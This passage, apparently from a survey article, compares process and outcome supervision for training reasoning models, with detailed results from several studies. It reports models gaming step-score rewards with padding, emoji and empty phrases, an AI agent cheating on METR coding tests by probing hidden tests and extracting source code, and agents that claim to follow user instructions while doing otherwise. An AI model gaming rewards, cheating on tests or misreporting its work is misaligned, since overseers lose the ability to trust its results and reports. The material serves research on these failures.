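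The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model (a model trained to produce scores that another model learns from). One predicted whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the other, trained on 9,856 step labels from human annotators, predicted whether the steps so far were correct. A reward model could help choose among 96 candidate solutions to a test problem or select solutions for further training.

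Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which the researchers call trace error, is the share of *right-answer* solutions that contain at least one wrong step. To estimate it, annotators read 200 right-answer solutions from each version.

| Training | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
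| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples, then answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
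| Human-written solutions, then answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error. Out of 1,000 problems, the first version answers 765 correctly and the second 777. But about 150 of the first version's correct answers rest on faulty reasoning, compared with about 90 of the second's. Someone who checked only the answers would see the difference of 12 problems but not the difference of about 60 in correct answers with faulty reasoning.

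Uesato and colleagues reduced the best published final-answer error on GSM8K from 16.8% to 12.7% and the best reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The earlier figures came from two different systems. Reasoning error is measured only on solutions with correct final answers. An answer-only score gives all of these full marks, so it would have been the same if their reasoning error had stayed at 14%. A pupil who asked for help with her homework would have learned nothing from one of these solutions, in which the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. The problem was about a man who changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" before arriving at the correct total of 12.

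Surprisingly, the system with the lowest reasoning error, 3.4%, used a reward model trained only on answers. The step-trained version's error was 3.8%, but the gap means little because it amounts to less than one of the 200 solutions. The annotators also disagreed often. The answer-trained system's error was 0.0% if both raters had to mark a step wrong and 6.8% if one was enough. The comparison between the first two rows is noisy too, but the version trained on its own right answers did worse by either standard.

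Answer labels probably produced sound steps because a reward model can detect a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. The answer-trained reward model's predictions agreed 85% of the time with the human step labels, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. In school mathematics a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so detecting bad steps is a good way to predict wrong answers. Errors that cancel out, as in the jacket problem, are too rare to make this method unreliable.

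Sound reasoning therefore required either feedback on steps or a reward model that had come to imitate such feedback. Outcome feedback was the more efficient way to get right answers alone, because people had to supply only one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

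### 800,000 marked steps at OpenAI

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using a stronger model, many more step labels and harder problems from a collection called MATH. Their large models were versions of GPT-4. One model, the generator, wrote solutions with one step per line, and the researchers trained reward models to judge them.

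Human markers labelled each line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid step that makes no progress. They knew the right final answer but had no reference solution. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. The team admitted only markers who agreed with its own verdicts on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Researchers still train on it. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fifth of it after removing duplicates.

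The team mostly showed its markers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the reward model has missed. After each batch, they retrained the reward model and looked for new solutions that fooled it. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. This is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law, because people spend their time on the errors that a high score conceals. But the team chose solutions mainly for their wrong answers, and only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, so a solution like the jacket one would rarely have reached a marker.

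The step-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied these probabilities to get one score for each solution. A very low probability for one step therefore gives the whole solution a low score, even if its final answer is right. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to each line of a sound three-line solution to the jacket problem. That solution scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If the model gives 0.05, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 to the lines of the four-line solution with cancelling errors, that solution scores about 0.004.

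Multiplying the step probabilities also puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage. A solution with five steps at 0.98 each scores 0.90, while one with twenty equally good steps scores 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this, but Lightman and colleagues found that it made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the team had kept out of training. The reward model scored all of them, and a program checked the final answer of the highest scorer. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) give these results:

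| Way of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Step-trained reward model | 78.2% |
| Answer-trained reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote among the 1,860 answers | 69.6% |

The step-trained model solved about 29 more problems out of 500 than the answer-trained one, and the gap grew with the number of candidates. There was a similar gap on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics examinations, where the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the third method 61.3%.

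However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The answer-trained model had over ten times as many, but they were a random sample rather than the convincing failures used to train the other model. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison on small models, using the large step-trained reward model instead of human markers. The small reward models were all trained on the same solutions, with only the labels differing. Those trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

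This smaller experiment also separates two benefits of step feedback. The researchers labelled whole solutions in two ways, by checking the final answer and by having the large reward model confirm that every step was right. The second method rejects right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and it worked noticeably better. Step labels did better still because they also locate the first error, which a single verdict on the whole solution cannot do.

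The OpenAI and DeepMind results probably differ because of the number of step labels. DeepMind's step-trained reward model had fewer than 10,000, and the curves in the OpenAI experiment suggest that a few step labels are about as useful as a large number of answer labels.

The 78.2% is itself an outcome metric, since it counts correct final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not report how many of those answers came from solutions with a wrong step. Their experiment shows that marking steps helps a system find correct answers. The DeepMind annotators who read the solutions provide more direct evidence for the claim that marking steps produces sound reasoning.

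### Choosing a solution is weaker pressure than training on the score

The OpenAI researchers deliberately kept the generator fixed, so it never learned from the step scores. They used the reward model only to choose among solutions the generator had already written, which puts much less optimization pressure on a measure than training does.

Suppose that one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that earns a high step score without solving the problem. If the developer only selects the highest-scoring of 1,860 candidates, there is about a 17% chance that the trick appears among them. If it does, it spoils that one problem, but selection doesn't make the generator more likely to use it on the next. Now suppose that the developer trains the generator on the highest-scoring solutions and that each round doubles the trick's frequency. After ten rounds, it appears in about one solution in ten.

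Even in the gentler test, the answer-trained reward model did slightly worse on the easiest fifth of the problems as the number of candidates rose, because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that it mistakenly scored highly. The step-trained model showed no such drop on the same candidates, but it also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each a different colour. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags match again. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, and the step-trained model accepted the count. The correct number is ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, and returning either one makes the bags match.

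Uesato and colleagues trained on step scores, apparently without trouble, but they trained for at most five rounds and kept the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test problems. If the model had started to gain higher step scores at the expense of right answers, this rule would have discarded that round. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about longer training without an answer check to decide when to stop.

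### How much a total reveals about its parts

Lightman and colleagues attribute the success of step labels to easier credit assignment. A reward model trained only on whether final answers are correct must learn to locate the errors in failed solutions without labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether this disadvantage is inherent. They had some reason to doubt it, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had done well when trained directly on outcomes.

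In their set-up, a task has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends only on the current situation and the action taken. The learner uses a fixed collection of past attempts to find a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The records list the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

A total can reveal more than one might expect. Take a task in which the first step is A or B and the second is C or D, and the second step is worth the same whichever came first. The records contain three totals:

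- A then C: 0.8
- A then D: 0.5
- B then C: 0.6

Nobody has tried B then D, but replacing C with D lowers the value by 0.3, so B then D must be worth 0.3. The learner still can't separate A's share of the 0.8 from C's. This doesn't matter for choosing between policies, because every attempt includes exactly one first step and one second step.

Jia and colleagues turn this into a general method. The learner fits step rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then adds these rewards to the data and runs any algorithm designed for step feedback.

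The estimated step rewards may contain errors that cancel, as in the jacket solution, with one estimate too high, another too low and the total right. Much of the proof deals with this problem. If many attempts reach the same situation by different routes, an error that cancels on one route will generally not cancel on another and will show up in the totals. The estimates for the steps before and after a frequently visited situation must therefore be fairly stable.

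The theorem states that, for any policy, the gap between its estimated and true value is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a situation to how often the records contain it there.

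The theorem shows that good coverage of single steps is enough for learning from totals. Many researchers had assumed that this requires good coverage of complete sequences, which becomes exponentially harder as tasks get longer. Suppose that a task has ten steps with two options each, that earlier choices don't affect later situations, and that a coin flip decided every step in the records. A policy that picks a fixed option at each step takes actions that each appear in half the attempts, so C is 2. Its complete ten-step sequence appears in only about one of every 1,024 attempts.

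The paper qualifies its summary, "no more statistically difficult", with "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon, H, is the number of steps. Those factors can still be large. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), having only totals adds exactly one factor of H to the number of examples needed, so a 20-step task may need about 20 times as many. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that makes different assumptions, puts the ratio at n/ln n for n steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Its figures deserve some caution, since the advantage disappears when its assumptions about the intermediate steps fail. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which only rules out an exponential gap.

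The theorem also requires that the true reward function be among the candidates and that the records cover whatever the new policy will do. Language models fit the second condition badly. When a model writes token by token, its current situation is all the text so far, so two different solutions never reach the same situation by different routes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing one common training method, that coverage of steps then becomes essentially coverage of whole sequences. The advantage from the theorem is therefore smallest for language models, the case that prompted the debate.

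The theorem also assumes a fixed set of records, but many systems gather new attempts as they learn. For these systems, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome feedback can be efficient under suitable conditions. They also construct two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while with step feedback it grows only with the square of that number.

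### When the answer key is wrong

These results all concern how many examples a learner needs, and they assume that the recorded total is the true one. If each of the four lines in the jacket solution is worth a quarter, the two correct lines earn a true total of 0.5, but marking with the answer key gives 1. With more records like this, the learner would only learn more precisely to score cancelling errors as highly as sound reasoning.

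The same applies to the agent that passes its tests by recognising the test invoices. It gets full marks, and no amount of data will show that customers' invoices are still wrong. If the records don't include the trick, coverage fails as soon as the trained agent discovers it, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore weakens the argument that models need process supervision to learn efficiently. It doesn't affect the argument from Goodhart's law, which is about whether the outcome measure tracks the goal. The theorem also assumes that step labels are correct, so it offers no protection against errors in them either.

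Some step scores even have the same faults as the outcome measure. To avoid paying human markers, a developer can have a model finish a task many times from a given point and count the successes. If the model succeeds 80% of the time before a certain step and 5% of the time after it, the step scores −0.75. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises these changes also maximises the outcome, whereas scoring a step by the success rate itself can lead to a much worse policy. Scoring the change is useful when the outcome measure is sound. In the invoice task, however, copying the expected totals earns a high score because it raises the agent's chance of passing the tests, and the scoring includes no independent judgement of the method.

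Much of this problem is hard to see in mathematics, because right steps and right answers nearly always go together. Uesato and colleagues expected the two to diverge in other domains. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may earn higher satisfaction ratings. OpenAI's post about the 2023 experiment, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, also says it is unknown how broadly the results will generalise beyond mathematics.

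*The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies the theory to multi-stage operations as well as reasoning, and includes the intermediate option of inspecting only every k-th step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revisits the DeepMind finding that a reward model can learn about steps from answers. It trains a small model on only 3,200 outcome-labelled examples to write out its reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. The model scored 77.7 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding wrong steps in mathematics, far above earlier reward models trained on outcomes.

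The same work covers AI agents that look things up and use tools. A wrong step doesn't always ruin an agent's result, so learning about steps from outcomes works less well here. Finding the wrong step is also hard to begin with. Before any of this training, the small model correctly located an agent's first wrong step in 42.5% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks.

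## Training a model on step scores and how the scores are gamed

OpenAI used its step-trained reward model only to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the step scores are also used to train the model that writes the solutions. After a few hundred rounds, that model may be writing text that looks nothing like the labelled solutions the reward model was trained on.

A developer also has to turn a list of step scores into a reward, and reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to any step without a mistake. A correct five-step solution gets 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, while a response that spends twenty steps restating the question and observing that 2 + 2 = 4, without solving the problem, gets 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the reward is the lowest step score instead of the sum, both get 0.9.

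The reward model scored all twenty trivial steps correctly, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. People rarely pad their solutions like this, so in ordinary work a high total may well indicate a good solution. Training pushes the total into a range where nobody has checked that relationship, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart. Using the lowest step score instead of the total removes the advantage of padding, but the padded response still scores as high as the real solution, so training needs something else that favors solving the problem.

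### Single words and emoji

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of padding in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model trained on mathematics problems with two rewards. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a reward model gave each step up to 1 point.

A larger model, rather than a human, labeled each step by trying eight times to finish the solution from that point. The step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Useless steps pass this test easily. If the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time and a pointless remark leaves that chance unchanged, the remark has a 94% chance of being labeled correct.

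The researchers measured accuracy on the MATH problems that OpenAI had also used:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Right answers | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data. The researchers reported this early figure because accuracy later fell so far. When they asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, without working anything out. Later steps were just one word or an emoji. The response earned 146.42 in total. Even a step that read "nothing" scored 0.13, so about forty such steps earned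 as much as a right answer.

Deducting a fixed amount for every step doesn't reliably prevent padding. With a deduction of 0.1, a trivial step that scores 0.9 still gains 0.8, and a deduction large enough to remove that gain would penalize useful steps too. Gao and colleagues tested per-step deductions by adding nonsense or repetition to correct solutions, and some of the padded versions still scored higher than the originals. Rescaling the step scores to a standard range, another common practice, only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after the second pass and 12.4% after the fifth.

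Their own repairs limit the total. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces anything above zero with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a trivial step earns nothing and a doubtful step that scores 0.4 loses 0.5. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each score and drops the last one. For a solution in four steps with scores s₁ to s₄, the total is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ = s₁

The total is the first step's score, however many steps follow. The same cancellation happens when the sum starts at any later step, so a step's credit includes its own score but not those of later steps. MONA cuts off later rewards in a similar way, but under Delta the final answer still affects every step's credit.

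Both repairs address the extremal failure, because padding can no longer raise the total without limit, but they don't correct errors in the individual scores. Under Delta, for example, an impressive opening line can still earn up to 1 point, although a right answer is worth five times as much. Training with both repairs also gives accuracy less than one percentage point higher than training on right answers alone. Training with the repaired scores beat training on right answers alone in nearly all comparisons on other models, but the strongest model improved only from 83.30% before training to 83.38% after.

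### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the gaming on adding up the step scores. People who use step scores to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest score, so the researchers proposed training on the lowest score too. They built a reward model from OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems.

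A nine-step solution from their training shows the effect of adding up step scores. The first three steps describe an approach, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Under the usual method, each step gets credit for its own score plus all later ones. The first step therefore got a credit of 2.54, and the fifth, where the first mistake occurred, got −1.07. Training on these credits makes the opening steps more frequent and the steps that carry out the approach rarer, until the model describes an approach and stops. When credit was instead based on a smooth approximation of the lowest step score, all nine credits were negative. The first step got −0.14, and the fifth got −0.32, the lowest of the nine.

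For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues report these averages over five sets of competition-level problems:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores | about 30% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Right answers | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score, with right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25, whether or not the researchers also rewarded right answers. When they used the lowest step score instead, training did not collapse, and the model gained the efficiency that supporters of step feedback had hoped for, matching the accuracy of a model trained on right answers in about 30% as many training steps.

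But the 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training. Around training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply, and something similar happened in every run that used step scores alone. A developer would have had to check the answers too to know when to stop training.

In these later failures the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it doesn't mark a polite remark as a mistake. A different way of calculating credit penalised solutions with many steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

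Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw the same collapse with another reward model that uses the lowest step score. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with no reward for right answers. Within 100 training steps, the model had a perfect reward of 1.0 and 0% accuracy because it answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

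Scoring a solution by its lowest step score encourages a model to write few real steps or none, because each real step is another chance of a bad mark. If the reward model marks down 5% of real steps, a five-step solution has a 77% chance of getting no bad mark and a twenty-step solution has a 36% chance, while a sentence that makes no mathematical claim is almost never marked down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward with the same bias, the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. If that probability is 0.9 for each step, five steps add up to −0.53 and twenty to −2.11, but one empty sentence with a probability of 0.99 scores −0.01.

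Using the lowest step score as the reward therefore fixes the extremal failure caused by very long solutions, but not the one caused by text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. It also makes random scoring errors matter more, because the reward for the whole solution depends on a single score.

Tiwari and colleagues also used a reward model that estimates the chance of eventual success, with its score at the last step as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. To measure how much of the rise came from wording, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to a second set of problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. Because accuracy was so low, the other 57% is hardly evidence of better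 reasoning.

The small model could solve almost none of these problems, so training had few good solutions to reinforce. As in the invoice example, the incentive to cheat is largest on tasks that a system can barely do. The experiment is weaker evidence about a model that often succeeds.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models to judge either steps or answers in reasoning tasks. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program instead compared the final answer with a key or ran the model's code against tests. A further reward for format only required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. During training, the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME problems.

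The paper gives three reasons for setting step reward models aside. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the procedure. The paper also conjectures that human reasoning patterns may keep a model from discovering better ones, which would be an argument against even a reward model that applied human standards perfectly.

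*DeepSeek-R1* presents the step reward model as a failed attempt but says such failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It also says step scores are good for choosing among finished answers, which fits the OpenAI results. The experiments with summed scores support the worry about gaming, but the claim that gaming "inevitably" occurs is stronger than the evidence, since training was stable in some later runs that combined repaired step scores with checked answers.

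DeepSeek's choice removes a learned scorer whose errors training could exploit, so it deals with the regressional and extremal failures on tasks that a program can check. A causal failure remains because anything that produces the right output is rewarded, including a solution with two errors that cancel out and code that detects its tests.

It also excludes tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing. For these, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and a reward model trained on preferences between answers. In the final stage of training, it applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. This limited how much DeepSeek optimized for the measure, but the company did not find a better one.

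DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which a reward based only on the answer does not penalize. DeepSeek then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance. This reward is a process metric, so the company did return to process feedback in a small way. A program can count the words, so the metric is harder to fool than a learned judgement of reasoning, but it measures only which language the model reasons in.

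### Rewards for progress

A step can be correct and still contribute nothing, so *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Restating the question doesn't change that chance, so it earns zero no matter how many times the model does it. The changes over a whole solution add up to the final chance minus the initial one, which limits the total reward without clipping.

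The researchers allow for trivial or wrong steps, because a model may need some of them to reach an answer. Their aim differs from that of DeepMind and OpenAI, whose markers judged whether the mathematics was right.

Setlur and colleagues show that using the model in training to estimate the chance of success after each step adds nothing, because training on final answers already produces exactly the same updates. They instead use a separate model, the prover, to finish the solution from each point. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model in training succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one. If the prover is the same model with four tries, it succeeds 34% of the time after the good step and 8% after the bad one, which widens the gap from 8 percentage points to 27. With a thousand tries, it succeeds almost every time after either step,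 and the gap disappears.

Adding the progress reward to the reward for the final answer reportedly raised accuracy by more than 6% compared with outcome reward models. It also reportedly increased sample efficiency five- to sixfold, so the model had to write far fewer solutions to learn. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2%.

Progress rewards address a causal failure by scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success, instead of by features that usually accompany success. The regressional failure remains, because any estimate of that chance from a limited number of attempts will be partly wrong. Progress rewards also have every fault of the answer check, such as giving full marks for copying the expected totals in the invoice task.

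*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes a more favourable view of step rewards in general, rating step reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models. It cites a theorem that adding a reward equal to the difference in value between two situations leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, a hiker who earns a coin for every metre climbed and pays one for every metre descended can't profit by walking in circles. Progress rewards have this form, but summed correctness scores don't, because each step's score is added separately and nothing is later subtracted. The experiment with the number sequence also contradicts the rating. When Gao and colleagues added a learned outcome score to the reward for right answers, accuracy stayed at 30.6%, while the summed step scores ruined the model.

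### Mixing step scores with checked answers

*Stop Summation* got its best result by using the lowest step score as the reward on all problems and adding a reward for correct answers on only a tenth of them, about 800. An empty response still gets a good step score, but it loses the correct-answer reward on problems with an answer key. The reward therefore again depends partly on solving the problem, and training stayed stable.

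The combination averaged 53.3%, five points above right answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one set of competition problems, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. Without that set, the averages are 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for right answers. The combination also had the highest average on the two other models, by two to four points, so the direction of the improvement looks more reliable than its size. A model from PRIME, a method that learns its step rewards from final answers during training, averaged 48.9%, close to right answers alone.

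The mixture also doesn't protect against errors in the answer check. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on another model, training ran for 360 steps without collapsing. Then the model began to write long, repetitive responses that the checker still marked correct, and training collapsed within five steps of the first such response. The researchers tried to detect the repetition automatically and give these responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed, much like the disguised shortcut in the invoice example.

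A similar problem occurred with models trained to write critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a process reward for critiques that resemble those written by people. At first the reward measured how many of the human points a model covered, and the model wrote an excessive number of critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for a while, but then the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first, which addresses that problem, but a model can still find other ways to game the reward as training continues.

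*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment on video editing in which a judge scored an AI agent's working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. When these scores had a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after the thirtieth training update while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, which can use up the steps available for the task, and often stopped before committing to a final result.

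As a remedy, the researchers reduced the weight of the process scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, then trained on outcomes alone. The agent averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes throughout, so the change mainly prevented further harm from the step scores. Reducing the weight limits the extremal failure because training stops optimizing the process scores before the habits become excessive. The researchers could choose when to do this because they had an outcome score and saw it fall. On a task without one, the rising process reward would have looked like success.

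## AI agents that finish the task but not in the way they were told

An outcome score can mislead even when nobody trains on it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three estimates of how long a programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, all based on the same runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

Each figure is a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent keeps running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and measured how consistently it finished each one.

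The estimates differ because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

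| Cheating runs count as | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose the model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four, passes three by cheating and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its 50% horizon is below 20 hours. If METR discards the three cheating runs, the model succeeds on four tasks out of seven, or 57%, and the horizon is above 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer still. The tests record the same seven passes in each case, so before calculating a time horizon, someone has to check how the model got each pass and decide whether it shows that the model can do the task.

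All three ways of scoring runs with cheating have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and the best guide to what the model will finish within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a pass, whether or not it follows the rules. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

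Records of an agent's steps can also help explain an incident. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR concluded from the records that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Fifty files in one call

Sometimes the user prescribes the method. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually, without scripts or helper agents. The assistant agrees, then summarises them all with a single batched call. Its answer still reads as if it had followed the instruction.

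Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which an agent claims to follow such an instruction, minus the share in which the log of its tool calls shows that it did. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest possible gap because it claimed to follow the instruction in all ten sessions but never did.

In the main experiment, six models each checked a set of 50 files ten times under each of four wordings. The table shows the percentage of files that each model opened individually.

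| Wording | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "check these files" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "as a senior auditor" | 100 | 31 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 62 |
| "deadline tomorrow" | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 48 |
| "do NOT batch read" | 100 | 100 | 93 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Shin's headline result, the row of zeros, shows what the models do by default rather than disobedience, unless another part of the prompt asked for individual reading. "Check these files" doesn't specify a method, and opening fifty files at once is a sensible way to check them. The last row is a better test of whether the models follow instructions, because its wording ruled out batch reading. Four of the six models then opened at least 90% of the files individually, while GPT-4o opened none that way and Llama only a tenth.

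Compliance also depended on the task. On average, the models complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision, but 4% of the time when told to find and mask personal data before analysing it, even though the masking task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. When told to read three sources separately and then compare them, they complied 20% of the time on average, though Claude Sonnet 4 always complied and three of the other models never did.

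Shin attributes this pattern to training, in which people who rate answers reward a detailed rationale but can't see whether the masking came first. This is plausible, but Shin did not measure the rewards any of these models received. Shin also warns that models skip the procedures the law requires, including audit trails, although the audit-trail task had the highest compliance.

Some of the follow-up experiments are more useful to people who work with such agents. A single mid-session correction worked in all 30 sessions that had begun with the default wording. The instruction's position mattered less than its content, though models followed it only 26% of the time when it was in a tool description. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance across three models from 0% to 75%. That is less surprising, since it removed the easy alternative, but Llama still reached only 24%.

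### Nine raters without the log

To test whether people could detect false claims of compliance, Shin asked ten volunteers to classify the text from 29 sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance. The main result excludes one rater who had information about the tool calls. The other nine hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The agent had complied in 15 of the sessions, and the majority recognised none of them.

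This is evidence that the raters judged badly, but the text may still have contained clues. Raters who suspected every claim would also have missed all 15. The volunteers weren't experts, and Shin accepts that experts might do better.

Six language models that judged the same text were right 40 to 53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from random guessing among three categories. However, because 15 of the 29 sessions were compliant, always answering "compliant" would have scored 52%. By that standard, the text helped the models very little.

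A program that read the tool-call log was right at least 95% of the time. The software that runs the tools writes this log, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. Counting individual reads and batch calls also takes no judgement. But the log can show only that an agent opened a file, not that it used the contents, so an agent could still do the hidden work that Byrnes described in his objection to step-by-step supervision. Shin planted errors in the files as a partial check, because an agent that reports them has probably read the text.

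### Two theorems and their assumptions

Shin also offers two theorems, one to explain why the gap exists and the other to show that nobody can detect it from text. The first has three assumptions:

- The user cares about what the agent did.
- The training reward depends only on what the agent wrote.
- The same text can accompany different behaviour.

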